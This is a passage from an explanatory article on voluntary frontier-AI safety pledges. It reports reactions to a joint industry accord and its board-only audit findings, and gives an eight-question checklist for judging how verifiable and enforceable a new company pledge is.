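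Opinions of the accord depend on what it is compared with. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord improves on the 2023 list because an auditor inside the company could answer questions that Wang's team had to leave open, such as whether anyone actually restricts access to the weights. But under the four layers, the auditor's findings go to the board and the company doesn't have to publish any of them, so the public could know that an audit took place without knowing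 what it found.

### A checklist for a new pledge

A reader with the text of a new pledge and an hour to spare can learn a good deal by asking these questions.

1. Which act, which model and what date? If the text names all three, a stranger can tell when the company has failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro became a dispute because the date was missing.
2. Was the company already doing it? Look for policies older than the pledge. A promise to continue may still be useful, but it is not a concession.
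3. What must the company publish, and by when? Without such a duty, outsiders will not be able to tell silence from failure.
4. What can the checker see? Someone who reads only public documents can't verify a promise about security or staffing.
5. Who picks the checker, who pays, and who can end the contract? If the answer is the company each time, look for an outside body that reviews the checker's work.
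6. Who hears the bad news? Findings that go only to the board, or only to a government that will not comment, put little public pressure on the company.
7. What follows a failure? Find the person or agency that has to act, and the law that lets them.
8. How can the company change the promise? A notice period matters most when a model is close to release.
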